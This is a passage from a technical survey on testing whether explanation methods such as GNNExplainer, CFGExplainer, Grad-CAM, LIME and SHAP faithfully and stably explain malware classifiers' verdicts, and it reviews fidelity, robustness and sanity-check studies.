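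The opposite pattern, necessary but not shown to be sufficient, appears in *PROVEX* (2025), which explains alerts from an intrusion detector that reads graphs of processes and files. Removing the edge from the web server nginx to the command shell bash lowered the anomaly score by 78% and cancelled the alert. Removing either of two other highlighted edges lowered it by 52% and 41%, and each of these cuts also cancelled the alert. The three drops add up to 171%, so the effects overlap, as they would if the detector responded to a chain of steps that breaks at any link. (The explainer there was GraphMask, not GNNExplainer.)

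### Two ways to remove an edge

The formulas don't define "remove". Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish deleting an edge from the graph from silencing the message it carries. The difference matters in graph convolutional networks (GCNs) because they scale every message by the number of neighbours, which changes when an edge is deleted.

If a block averages three incoming messages with the values 6, 0 and 0, it receives 2. Silencing the two edges that carry zeros leaves the average at 2, but deleting them leaves only one neighbour, so the average rises to 6. A GIN, another common type of graph network, adds the messages up without scaling them, so silencing and deleting give the same result.

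Di Mauro and colleagues tested both operations on molecules, Reddit discussions and artificial graphs. They held each GNNExplainer ranking fixed and changed only how they removed the edges. Fidelity measured with the class score differed in seven of the 11 combinations of dataset and network where the two operations could give different results. They don't consider either operation the correct one. A common software version of GNNExplainer silences messages while it searches for the mask, so a test that deletes edges uses a somewhat different operation from the one used to find the mask. For programs, deleting an edge corresponds to removing a jump, which is probably closer to what an analyst has in mind.

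If the preparation step added a reverse edge for every jump, the test should normally remove both edges, because deleting only one leaves the two nodes connected.

### The first comparison on malware

Herath and colleagues, who describe their work as the first on explaining graph-based malware classification, compared four explainers on 1,056 control flow graphs. The graphs were spread evenly over 12 classes, 11 malware families and one of benign programs. The classifier, a GCN with three layers, reached an accuracy of 98% on whole graphs. They then kept only the top-ranked blocks and measured its accuracy again:

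| Explainer | Top 10% of blocks | Top 20% of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 10.5% | 16.7% |
| SubgraphX | 15.9% | 19.5% |
| PGExplainer | 19.0% | 33.9% |
| CFGExplainer | 52.4% | 70.6% |

Guessing at random among 12 classes would give 8.3% accuracy, so GNNExplainer's subgraphs were nearly useless to the classifier. Subgraphs from CFGExplainer, the method Herath and colleagues designed, preserved most verdicts.

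A better baseline than 8.3% would be the classifier's accuracy on a random fifth of each program's blocks, since those blocks could still contain enough of the family's typical code to be recognised. Herath and colleagues didn't measure this, so we can't tell whether GNNExplainer was slightly better than random selection or worse.

In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery*, Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021) compared 12 explainers with random rankings on three networks that look for security flaws in source code. For each explainer, they removed growing shares of the top-ranked nodes and summarised the drop in accuracy as the area under a curve. GNNExplainer scored 0.08, 0.15 and 0.29 on the three networks, and random rankings scored 0.08, 0.18 and 0.19, so GNNExplainer beat chance only on the third. The first network was barely more accurate than chance even before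 nodes were removed, so its result is weak evidence. On the second, CAM was the only one of the 12 methods to beat the random ranking. These networks weren't malware classifiers, but code graphs are much closer to control flow graphs than molecules are.

In Herath and colleagues' results, SubgraphX's accuracy for the Vundo family fell from 66.7% with the top 10% of blocks to 16.7% with the top 20%. Unless this is a misprint, adding blocks made the family much harder to recognise, which suggests that the network was responding to the unusual shape of the fragments. With the top 20% of blocks, the benign class had the highest accuracy of all 12 classes for both GNNExplainer (38%) and SubgraphX (36%). Perhaps the network tends to classify small fragments as benign, whatever they contain.

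It's also unclear whether the accuracy test removed blocks completely. CFGExplainer's published pseudocode deletes a block's edges but leaves its 12 features in the input, so the block's contents can still affect the verdict, as with an edge mask. If the accuracy test did the same, the input for the "top 20%" subgraphs still included features from the other 80% of blocks.

### Does CFGExplainer find the classifier's reasons?

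CFGExplainer learns from many files which blocks help a second classifier predict the class. It could therefore select blocks that identify a family even if the original network did not rely on them.

Training on the original network's verdicts instead of the true labels should help prevent this. But the original network is right 98% of the time, so a model trained on its verdicts learns almost the same thing as one trained on the true labels.

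The accuracy test is better evidence, because it runs the selected blocks through the original network. It shows that this network can usually recognise the class from those blocks, but not that it relied on them when classifying the whole program. Suppose every file of a family has both an unusual start-up routine and an unusual decryption loop, and the network classifies whole programs mainly by the loop. If CFGExplainer selects the start-up routine, and the network can also recognise the family from that, the test counts the selection as a success.

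Removing the start-up routine from the whole program would expose the mistake, because the verdict would hardly change. Herath and colleagues tested subgraphs only by keeping them. Their results therefore support the claim that CFGExplainer finds sufficient subgraphs much more often than the other three methods, but they don't show whether it finds what the classifier used.

### Connected subgraphs and the 81% baseline

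Shokouhinejad and colleagues ran both tests in their 2025 study of consistency. They combined 2,146 malicious files from two collections with 510 benign files from a third, and extracted the graphs by symbolic execution, which finds the possible paths through a program. Their three-layer GCN was 94.74% accurate. They compared GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and three gradient-based methods (Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Saliency), keeping between 5% and 95% of the edges.

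The gradient-based methods preserved the most accuracy, followed by PGExplainer and then GNNExplainer. This order was the same for subgraphs made of the top-ranked edges and for connected subgraphs built with Greedy Edge-wise Composition. The connected subgraphs preserved more accuracy for every explainer, and nearly doubled it for GNNExplainer whenever the subgraph had less than 90% of the edges.

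Accuracy nearly doubled when only the way of picking edges from the same rankings changed, so it can't measure the ranking alone. Shokouhinejad and colleagues suggest that the network handles scattered pieces badly because it learned from connected graphs. That is plausible, but then part of the gain may come from connectedness alone. Growing connected subgraphs from random scores would show how much of it does.

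About 81% of the files are malicious, although the paper calls the dataset balanced. If the test files have the same mix, a network that labeled every fragment malicious would reach 81% accuracy without using the explanation, so high accuracies on subgraphs are less impressive than they look. With scattered edges, accuracy was low enough that it could nearly double, so it can't have been far above 50%. That is much worse than labeling every fragment malicious would achieve. The network must have called many malicious fragments benign, even when most of the edges were still there. Reporting accuracy separately for malicious and benign files would show both problems.

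The methods ranked similarly on fidelity, with the three gradient-based methods having the highest Fidelity+ and the lowest Fidelity−. The researchers also built RankFusion, which merges the rankings of the two best explainers and was modestly more accurate than the better of the two. Where the two rankings disagree strongly about an edge, RankFusion follows whichever explainer had the higher subgraph accuracy at that size. Because it uses subgraph accuracy to build the explanation, a small gain on that measure is not surprising.

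To measure consistency, Shokouhinejad and colleagues made 20 altered copies of each graph, ten with some nodes removed and ten with some edges removed. The number removed was about 1% plus the logarithm of the total, or roughly 110 edges in a graph of 10,000. They kept the copies on which the verdict stayed the same and the network's internal vector for the graph changed little. Then they explained each copy, computed its fidelity scores and took the spread:

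$$\Delta^{+} = \max_i \text{Fidelity}^{+}(G'_i) - \min_i \text{Fidelity}^{+}(G'_i)$$

and likewise for Fidelity−. The spread was generally narrow for Fidelity+ and somewhat wider for Fidelity−.

This compares only the scores of the explanations. In the ransomware example, the explainer could mark the local-disk routine in one copy and the network-drive routine in the next. The two subgraphs would share no edges, but their fidelity scores would be nearly the same, so the explainer would count as consistent by this measure. The narrow bands show that the quality of the explanations, as measured by fidelity, was steady. To find out whether the explainer will mark the same code again, an analyst needs to compare the edges.

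### Fragments as out-of-distribution inputs

A classifier that is accurate on whole programs may not be accurate on fragments, because it was never trained on them. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, give an example from chemistry. In a dataset of molecules that may cause mutations, the accepted explanation is a group of three atoms with two bonds. No molecule in the dataset consists of that group alone, so the network's output on it is close to arbitrary. A control flow graph cut down to a tenth of its blocks has the same problem. It has blocks that nothing jumps to, loops without an exit and far fewer neighbours per block than any real program.

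Their remedy is to change the graph only slightly. Robust Fidelity+ removes a random 10% of the explanation's edges instead of all of them. Robust Fidelity− keeps the whole explanation together with a random 90% of the other edges. If $E_\alpha$ keeps each edge with probability $\alpha$, the two scores for one file are

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(G) - f(G \setminus E_{0.1}(G_S))\right] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[f(G) - f(G_S \cup E_{0.9}(G \setminus G_S))\right]$$

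and they estimate each average from 50 random draws.

Zheng and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets in which a known pattern determines the label. They gradually damaged the correct explanation by removing some of its edges and adding wrong ones, and checked whether fidelity got worse as the damage grew. Ideally, Fidelity+ would have a rank correlation of −1 with the damage. The robust version reached −0.99 or better in seven of eight combinations of network and dataset, and the ordinary version did so in only one. With a GCN on the molecules, the correlation was −0.19 for the ordinary version and −1.00 for the robust one.

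In the eighth combination, both versions had a correlation of +1.00, so the worst explanations got the best scores. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the network generalised poorly there. The whole test also assumes that the network relies on the pattern that determines the label. If the network relies on something else, a faithful score should disagree with the "correct" explanation.

Such small changes can make the scores hard to interpret for programs. In a graph of 10,000 edges with 1,000 in the explanation, Robust Fidelity+ removes about 100 edges. This may barely change the output, so the test needs the raw class score and enough random draws. Robust Fidelity− keeps about 9,100 edges. If removing any 10% of the edges usually leaves the verdict unchanged, even an empty explanation gets an almost perfect score. Both scores should therefore be compared with those of random subgraphs of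 the same size. Neither score solves the problem of duplicate evidence, because removing a tenth of one encryption routine changes the output even less than removing all of it.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the robust scores, like the ordinary ones, don't account for the size of the explanation and always give the whole graph the best possible result. Comparisons make sense only between subgraphs of equal size. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) follows this rule and uses fidelity only to compare explainers under the same test, not to measure whether an explanation is meaningful.

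Another approach is to fine-tune the network for incomplete graphs, as *F-Fidelity* (2024) does. As with retraining on masked images, the test then applies to a slightly different network from the one that gave the verdict.

### Why faithfulness scores disagree

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, showed that the common faithfulness scores share one template. Each score measures how much the output moves when part of the graph is changed. The scores differ in which changes they allow and how they measure the movement. The researchers also proved that, for some networks and graphs, the same explanation can get the best possible value under one set of changes and the worst under another.

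Their practical example is milder. They scored the explanations of three networks for sufficiency in two tests. One test swapped the rest of each graph for parts of another graph and deleted random edges, while the other only deleted random edges. LECI came first in one test (81 points to GSAT's 78) and second in the other (82 to 84). Those gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs, so the example shows that rankings can change, but not that they change much.

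Fidelity+ and its robust version don't penalise irrelevant edges in the explanation. If a malware verdict depends on five edges, a subgraph with only those five gets the same Fidelity+ as one with 500 more that have no effect, though an analyst would much prefer the smaller one. Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation, based on the average graph size in the dataset. In a large explanation with many irrelevant edges, most of the deletions hit those edges and the score falls. When the researchers enlarged one network's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the proposed score dropped from 54 to 34, while robust Fidelity+ rose from 18 to 21.

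They also prove that a perfectly faithful explanation can be uninformative. Some graph networks are injective, meaning roughly that they give different internal vectors to different graphs. Every part of the graph then has some influence on the output, so the only explanation that includes everything relevant is the whole graph. GCNs like those in the two malware studies are generally not injective, so the proof doesn't cover them directly. But if a network pools the vectors of all blocks, most blocks still shift the output a little, and much the same problem arises. It is therefore more useful to measure how much of the verdict a small subgraph accounts for.

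### Explanations that pass without explaining

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, found a more alarming failure in a different kind of network, called a self-explaining network. In these networks, an extractor selects a subgraph, and a classifier gives the verdict based on that subgraph. The subgraph is meant to be the explanation.

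The main example from Azzolin and colleagues is a task where the network must say whether a graph has more red or blue nodes. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which carry no information about the answer. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if blue is more common and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn that violet means "blue" and green means "red". The network is then always right, but its explanation is always an irrelevant node. They prove that several popular designs can reach the lowest possible error in this way.

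They then trained three designs to do this deliberately on four datasets. Accuracy stayed close to normal in most cases, and the networks usually highlighted the irrelevant parts they had been assigned, such as punctuation in sentences. They also measured how often existing faithfulness scores rejected these explanations. Five of the seven scores could be used on all four datasets, and each accepted at least 92% of the bad explanations for at least one combination of network and dataset. On the molecules, Fidelity+ rejected only 4–5% of them, while Robust Fidelity− rejected at least 70%. Robust Fidelity− rejected none in one of the red-and-blue tests.

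This also happened without any deliberate training. A network for recognising handwritten digits reached an accuracy of about 87% while highlighting background pixels.

Their own test keeps the explanation, adds back many selections from the rest of the graph and records the largest change in the output. With 50 attempts per graph, it rejected between 48% and 100% of the planted explanations. The test is deliberately strict and may reject a good explanation because one of the combinations is unlike the graphs the network was trained on. It also can't detect when an explanation includes unnecessary parts. One network highlighted entire sentences and had a rejection rate of zero.

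The secret code problem doesn't apply to GNNExplainer, which works on a network whose training is already finished. That network never receives the mask when it gives its verdict, so it can't learn that a certain highlight stands for "malicious". CFGExplainer is more exposed to this problem because it trains a scoring network and a second classifier together. The proof doesn't cover CFGExplainer, but in principle the scoring network could learn to mark blocks that signal the class to the second classifier. The original network took no part in that training and would probably not respond to such a signal as the second classifier does, which is another reason to run every test on the original network.

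The weakness of the scores also applies to subgraphs, which may pass one kind of test and fail another. This can happen with GNNExplainer because its search favours evidence for the verdict and drops evidence against it. A subgraph can therefore seem sufficient on its own but no longer produce the verdict once some of the opposing evidence is restored.

An analyst can check for this by keeping the marked edges, adding random sets of the other edges in several sizes, and recording both the lowest and the average probability. The analyst should then repeat the procedure with random subgraphs of the same size and connectedness. If the verdict stays the same in nearly all combinations with the marked subgraph but often changes with the random ones, the evidence for sufficiency is much stronger than a single Fidelity− value could provide. Testing necessity still requires removing the subgraph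 from the whole program.

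## Checking that an explanation changes only when it should

Masking a region or removing a subgraph tests one explanation against the classifier's output. Analysts can also compare explanations with each other. An explanation should stay the same when they restart the explainer or edit the file in a way that makes no difference to the classifier. It may change when they retrain the classifier or switch to another explainer. It should no longer resemble the original when they replace the classifier's weights with random numbers, because this erases what the network learned.

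### Measuring the overlap

Each of these checks needs a measure of how similar two explanations are. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, compared five explainers on Android malware classifiers and used the Dice coefficient. For two sets of top-ranked features, $A$ and $B$, it is

$$\frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The overlap between two sets is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. For one app, the explainer LORE returned four conditions, and SHAP's top four features included only one of them, a call that reads the phone's own number. The overlap is therefore 2 × 1 / (4 + 4) = 0.25.

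Whether an overlap of 0.25 is high depends on the number of features. Two random sets of $k$ features out of $n$ overlap by $k/n$ on average. Fan and colleagues worked with 295 features, so two random sets of four would overlap by about 0.01. A 7 × 7 heatmap has only 49 cells, so two random sets of ten cells would overlap by about 0.20, and 0.25 would be close to chance.

The overlap measure ignores the direction of an effect. For the same app, the top five features from LIME and SHAP shared one feature, the permission to read text messages, but its weight was positive under LIME and negative under SHAP. The measure also ignores how close cells are to each other. If the only hot cell moves one place to the right, the overlap drops to zero, although both cells cover strips from the same range of the file. For heatmaps, a rank correlation over all cells would be a useful addition.

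### Another random seed

Grad-CAM runs the network forwards and backwards once, with no random step, so a second run on the same file gives the same heatmap. If the heatmaps differ, the likely cause is a software mistake, such as leaving on dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons.

LIME and SHAP use randomly altered copies of the input, and their explanations vary much more. Warnecke and colleagues measured the difference when they compared explanation methods for security systems. They used four neural networks: two that detect Android malware, one that detects malicious PDF files and one that finds security flaws in source code. They chose six methods that work on every common type of network, which ruled out Grad-CAM. The six were LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP and LEMNA. LRP passes the score backwards through the network layer by layer, and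 LEMNA fits a mixture of linear models to altered copies of the input.

They had six criteria. Accuracy is how fast the score falls when the top features go, and sparsity is how few features get a sizeable weight. Completeness requires a usable explanation for every input. The others are stability between runs, speed, and robustness against manipulation. These are the averages over the four networks:

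| Method | Score remaining (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |

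LIME, LEMNA and SHAP also failed on completeness. They work only if some altered copies of an app get the opposite verdict, but removing random features from a benign app rarely makes it look malicious. For one Android detector, this left more than 65% of the dataset without a usable explanation. All six methods got the lowest rating for robustness. Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP.

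The last three methods have an overlap of 1.000 because they repeat a fixed calculation, so this is not evidence that the calculation is right. On the Android detector that reads raw instructions, the top 50 features from two LIME runs overlapped by only 0.04. An app there can have over 500,000 instructions, and LIME fitted its linear model to 500 altered copies, far too few to determine that many weights. More copies would probably help, but each run would take longer.

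GNNExplainer starts from a random mask, so its explanation can change between runs even when the program and classifier stay the same. In the five-block ransomware example, the starting values alone decided whether the two-edge subgraph contained C→D and B→C or C→D and B→D. These subgraphs share one of their two edges, an overlap of 0.5. The amount of variation depends on how many edges are nearly tied in importance, so a figure from other graphs can't establish how much the explanation will vary for a particular program.

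An analyst should therefore run GNNExplainer with, say, ten seeds and count how often each edge appears in the explanation. Edges that appear in all ten runs don't depend on the seed. An edge that appears in five may be irrelevant, or it may be one of two interchangeable edges. Removing it together with its possible substitutes, as in the test for duplicate encryption routines, helps to tell which.

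### Changes that leave the verdict alone

The easiest change is to add noise to the image. In *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, Bhavikatti and Stamp did this for eight ways of turning a file into an image. They trained a network for each on 17 malware families, added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 (on a 0–255 scale) to 50 images per type, and recomputed each image's Grad-CAM map five times.

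For ordinary byte images, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was 0.934, and the hottest 20% of pixels overlapped by 0.841, compared with 0.20 expected by chance. The least stable image type was a spiral that arranges bytes by how informative they are, with a correlation of 0.547 and an overlap of 0.513.

Bhavikatti and Stamp also measured faithfulness by restoring and masking the hottest pixels. Across their eight image types, the rank correlation between faithfulness and stability is only about −0.33, which could easily be chance. The most faithful type ranked seventh in stability, but the most stable type ranked third in faithfulness, and the spiral did poorly on both. These results give little support to their description of the stability ranking as nearly the inverse of the faithfulness ranking, or to the fundamental tension they infer between correct and robust explanations.

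The comparison between image types is also weak because the same noise affects them differently. It shifts values slightly in a byte image, but in an image that shows how often each pair of bytes occurs, it adds occurrences of pairs that the file doesn't contain. The maps also explain the file's true family instead of the classifier's verdict. The network for byte images had an accuracy of 0.592, so for about 41% of its test files the map would explain a class that the network did not predict.

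Shifting every byte of a program by a few units would break it. A more realistic test edits the file itself, for example by replacing instructions with equivalent ones. Brosolo and colleagues did this in *The Road Less Traveled* with an automatic rewriting tool, and also packed files with UPX. Their network sorted files into 15 families. Its F1 score, which combines missed files and false assignments, was 87.8% on the original files, 84.7% on the rewritten ones and 35.7% on the packed ones.

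Replacing a few instructions hardly changed the heatmaps, which is the right result when the verdicts hardly change. But this test is fairly easy to pass, because the replacements barely alter the image and the researchers compared the maps by eye.

After packing, the highlighted area moved from the top of the image towards the bottom, most clearly with HiResCAM and SHAP. The paper attributes this to the overlay, the data appended after the last section, which UPX copies unchanged. The network would then be relying on the one part of the file it still recognises. This is plausible, but not every file has an overlay, so comparing packed files with and without one would test it. Packing changes almost everything else in the file, and most of the verdicts became wrong, so the shift isn't a sign of a bad explainer. The useful comparison is between the maps from before and after packing for files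 that kept their verdict.

A classifier can give the same verdict after an edit but for different reasons. Suppose a malware family has one marker in .rdata and another in .data, and an edit destroys the first. The score may stay the same because the second marker is enough, and a faithful heatmap should then move. If the explanation changes but the score doesn't, masking the regions highlighted before and after the edit, in both versions of the file, shows whether the classifier now relies on different evidence. When an edit inserts bytes, the comparison has to use offsets in the original file, because everything after the insertion moves to different pixels.

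Graph explanations can be very fragile. *Trustworthy anomaly detection for smart manufacturing* (Li, 2025) found that small, deliberately chosen changes to a graph could produce a very different subgraph without changing the prediction, so someone could manipulate an explanation on purpose. GNNExplainer was among the methods affected. The experiments used networks that classify single nodes, and they tested deliberate changes, which show how severe the effect can be but not how often ordinary edits cause it.

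Random changes are more relevant to this check. Li describes an earlier study in which researchers flipped a random 20% of the edges, kept the graphs whose prediction stayed the same, and judged the six explainers they tested to be fragile. But 20% is a large change, equal to 2,000 added or deleted jumps in a program with 10,000 edges. Li also cites a comparison in which PGExplainer's explanations were about 35% less unstable than the average for other explainers. Shokouhinejad and colleagues made much smaller changes to malware graphs, but their consistency scores don't compare the edges themselves.

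For programs, a good test is to split a block in two with an unconditional jump, which doesn't change what the program does. If the split turns B into B1 and B2, an explanation that included the edge B→C should now include B2→C. The split also lengthens every path through B by one step, so in a network with three rounds of message passing, some blocks no longer receive information from blocks that used to be three steps away. This can change the classifier's score, so the analyst should check that the raw score is the same before attributing a changed explanation to the explainer.

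### A retrained network

Training the same network again from a different random start usually gives almost the same accuracy, but not necessarily the same reasons for its verdicts. If two clues identify a malware family equally well, chance can decide which one the network relies on.

Fan and colleagues take the stricter view that an explainer that captures the real reason for a verdict should return the same features for very similar models. They trained random forests (classifiers that take a vote among many decision trees) with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees and explained each app's verdict under all four. The overlap between explanations was about 0.85 for LIME and SHAP, below 0.6 for LORE and Anchor, and below 0.4 for LEMNA. In one case, LORE's explanation required that the app not send text messages under one forest and that it send them under the next. Training four forests of 100 trees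 with different seeds gave similar results.

The argument is reasonable for these forests. Their ten most informative features were nearly the same, so large differences between the explanations probably come from the explainer. The argument is much less convincing for neural networks, which can differ more between training runs.

LIME's 0.85 is also hard to reconcile with the 0.35 that Warnecke and colleagues found when they changed only the seed. The number of features can't fully explain the difference, because LIME reached just 0.446 on their PDF detector, which had only 135 features. The classifiers also differed, and the number of altered copies may have too. LIME's stability evidently varies with the setup, so an analyst has to measure it on the classifier in question.

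In an experiment close to retraining, Warnecke and colleagues trained substitute neural networks with one, two and three layers to imitate existing detectors, then explained the originals and the substitutes with LRP. LRP has no random step, so any differences came from the networks. The top ten features of a substitute and its original overlapped by about 0.7 for an Android detector and about 0.55 for a PDF detector. Networks that give largely the same verdicts can therefore differ in three or four of their top ten features.

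Heatmaps can differ more between networks of different designs. In *Through the Static*, Brosolo and colleagues trained six convolutional networks on three malware datasets and averaged the heatmaps for each family. On their own dataset, the networks' accuracies ranged only from 0.940 to 0.969. For some families in an older dataset, three of the networks highlighted the same area. But for the family AntiFW, a ResNet50 and a DenseNet121 mostly used the top of the image, while an EfficientNetB0 used something else.

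The paper compares the networks using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which has a maximum of 1, for identical images. The published values for pairs of networks range from 1.3 to 3.4, so they can't be the averages the paper describes, and only their order is usable. ResNet50 and EfficientNetB0 were the least similar pair with both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. With Grad-CAM, the most similar pair was VGG16 and a modified version of it, as one would expect.

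The study also compares the maps of different families within one network and treats large differences as a sign of a more robust model, which doesn't follow. A network that told every family apart by the value of one header field would produce maps that all look the same, yet it might be robust. Fan and colleagues make a similar assumption when they reward explanations that are alike within a family and different between families. By that measure, LIME scored 0.61 and LEMNA 0.14. But two files from one family can have different reasons for their verdicts, and files from two families can share a reason if both families send costly text messages.

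An explanation used to justify a single verdict must come from the exact network that gave the verdict, and it must be redone after the network is updated. A team choosing a classifier can learn more from how explanations vary across retrained networks. If ten retrained networks all rely on .rdata, the dataset probably offers no equally good alternative. If some rely on .rdata and others on the import table, either clue may be enough.

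Tests of GNNExplainer or LIME need to subtract the effect of the random seed first. If explanations from two runs on the same network overlap by 0.9 and explanations from retrained networks overlap by 0.5, most of the difference comes from the networks. If both overlaps are 0.5, the comparison provides no information about the networks.

### A different explainer

Explainers often disagree about the same verdict. Fan and colleagues found that the average overlap among five methods was below 0.3 on every dataset. Warnecke and colleagues found that all six methods picked different top-ten features for a detector of flaws in source code. In one code fragment, which copied 100 characters into a space for 50, Integrated Gradients highlighted the call that filled the source text, while LIME highlighted the call that copied it and gave the filling call a negative weight.

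It is tempting to conclude that at least one of the methods must be wrong. Sometimes that's true, but they also answer different questions. Take a classifier whose score is 1 if a file contains marker $a$ or marker $b$ or both, and 0 otherwise. For a file with both markers, three methods give these results:

- Occlusion, which masks one part at a time, gives each marker 0, because the other marker keeps the score at 1.
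- SHAP gives each marker 0.5. Whichever marker comes first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, and SHAP averages over both orders.
- Sufficiency, the test of keeping one marker alone, gives each marker 1.

All three are correct. Occlusion measures what one marker adds when everything else is present, SHAP divides the credit among the markers, and sufficiency measures the effect of a marker on its own. An analyst can often resolve the disagreement by stating which of these measures matters for the justification.

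*The Road Less Traveled* compares HiResCAM, SHAP and occlusion for each malware family, and their results sometimes conflict. For Elkern, the HiResCAM maps were bright at the top and bottom of the image, but the occlusion maps showed no clear area. One possible explanation is that the network can recognise Elkern from either end of the file, so masking one end changes little. Masking both ends together would test this.

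In other families the three methods were closer. For AntiFW, all three marked the header, although HiResCAM marked its left part and the other two marked a small spot just after that. For Debris, all three marked the area right behind the header, which is empty in files of this family. For WBNA, HiResCAM marked areas that the other two did not. No method showed a pattern for Lamer, although the network classified it well. Brosolo and colleagues conclude that the network uses different information for each Lamer file. This makes sense because the label groups malware by tactics rather than shared code, so averaging over the family could hide clear maps of single files. All the HiResCAM maps should be read with some caution, because this network ends in more than one linear layer and the method's guarantee doesn't apply.

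Agreement between two explanation methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because their formulas may be equivalent. Bhavikatti and Stamp compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM and found an average difference of 0.00000004 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is better explained by their network's global average pooling, which makes the two formulas identical whatever layers follow, than by the small size of the last feature maps, as they suggest. The difference is therefore rounding error, and the second method adds no evidence. Neither map gives exact contributions, because this network has two linear layers after the averaging.

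Even less similar methods can fail in the same way. LIME, SHAP and occlusion all overwrite parts of the input and measure how the score changes. If the network responds strongly to black areas because they resemble padding, all three can mark the same region as important for the wrong reason. Every explainer of a byte image also works on the same reduced picture, so none can reveal that resizing discarded most of the file. The close agreement between Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP in de Jonge's family averages may likewise reflect shared limitations.

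Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they fail in different ways. If Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, and occlusion, which alters the input, mark the same region, the two most obvious kinds of error, misleading gradients and artefacts of the altered input, are less likely. Both results could still depend more on the image than on the network, for instance if both methods highlight the only part that isn't blank.

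### Random weights

One way to test whether an explanation depends on what a network learned is to replace the trained weights with random ones and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Their simplest example is the score $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, for which the gradient explanation is the pair $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation. For real networks, they randomized either more and more layers until no trained weights were left, or a single layer while keeping the others. They then compared the heatmaps from before and after.

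Plain Grad-CAM passed because its maps changed along with the weights. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back to the image, failed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that its maps were independent of the weights. The maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two methods' maps to get finer detail, were also independent of the weights. That finer detail comes from guided backpropagation, so an analyst who finds Grad-CAM's maps too coarse has reason not to rely on Guided Grad-CAM instead.

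A second version of the test retrains the network on shuffled labels. The network can then only memorise the files, so an explanation that stays the same does not depend on what distinguishes malware from benign files. This version also works for classifiers without layers, such as random forests.

Fan and colleagues call their study of Android malware a sanity check too, but they randomised neither weights nor labels. They wanted tests for explainers that work without access to a classifier's internals. They repeated Adebayo and colleagues' warning that an edge detector would look very stable even though it ignores the classifier, so they also changed each app's top-ranked features and checked whether the verdict changed. LIME came first on this measure as well.

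A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), disputes how much the weight test proves by showing that the outcome depends on the images and the task. If a picture contains a single object on an empty background, the explainer may highlight that object for both a trained and a random network, and this similarity doesn't prove that the explainer ignores the weights. The study therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed the test equally well.

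Passing this test can also be misleading. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that results depend on how one draws the random weights, and suggests that a randomised network may have noisier gradients, in which case a map can change because of the noise. A method that turned the weights into a random pattern would pass every time, so a pass removes only one reason for distrust.

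Byte images are prone to the single-object problem because a small program padded with zeros appears as a patch of texture on a black background. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that in a simple untrained network, the expected Grad-CAM heat grows with the brightness of the image, so a random network's map may follow packed data as closely as a trained one's. A fair comparison uses several randomised networks. If the trained network's map resembles theirs about as much as they resemble each other, the heat depends on the image rather than on training. A file with several textured sections makes a better test than one that is mostly padding.

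If the analyst runs GNNExplainer with a new seed on the randomised network, the subgraph may change for that reason alone, which would look like a pass. The mask should start from the same values both times, and the analyst should explain the same class. If the subgraph then stays largely the same, the starting values or the shape of the graph determined it, not the classifier. This could well happen in large programs, where the size penalty can outweigh the effect of nearly every edge. Repeating the test with a lower penalty would show whether the penalty was the cause.

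## Finding out whether the classifier relies on a shortcut

If a classifier flags a file because of the compiler that built it, a heatmap that marks the compiler's traces is a faithful explanation, but the verdict is still poorly justified. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) note in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that deciding whether a feature is a shortcut takes domain expertise. For malware, it helps to ask whether harmless programs commonly have the feature, and whether an attacker could change it without changing what the program does. The second question isn't decisive by itself, since an attacker can also reword a ransom note, which is a good reason to flag a file.

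The first step is to check that the explanation is faithful, because a heatmap can suggest a shortcut that the classifier doesn't use. Rietveldt (2026), in *Classifying Packed Malware with Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks on the same collection of files as de Jonge, packed in 11 ways. Rietveldt made the heatmaps with ScoreCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that uses each feature map as a mask and measures how the score changes. They marked the code section almost as strongly when it was compressed as when it was readable, which seemed to show reliance on packing. But when Rietveldt overwrote the compressed code with random noise, the F1 score stayed at about 0.999.

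Rietveldt concludes that the network doesn't use the compressed code, which is probably true of the code's exact bytes. But compressed data already looks like noise, so overwriting it with noise barely changed the image, and the network could still have relied on the presence or length of a noisy block. Rietveldt acknowledges that the choice of noise may have biased the result. Repeating the test with zeros would help, although the network's output could also change simply because the input is unfamiliar.

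### Traces of the compiler and the certificate

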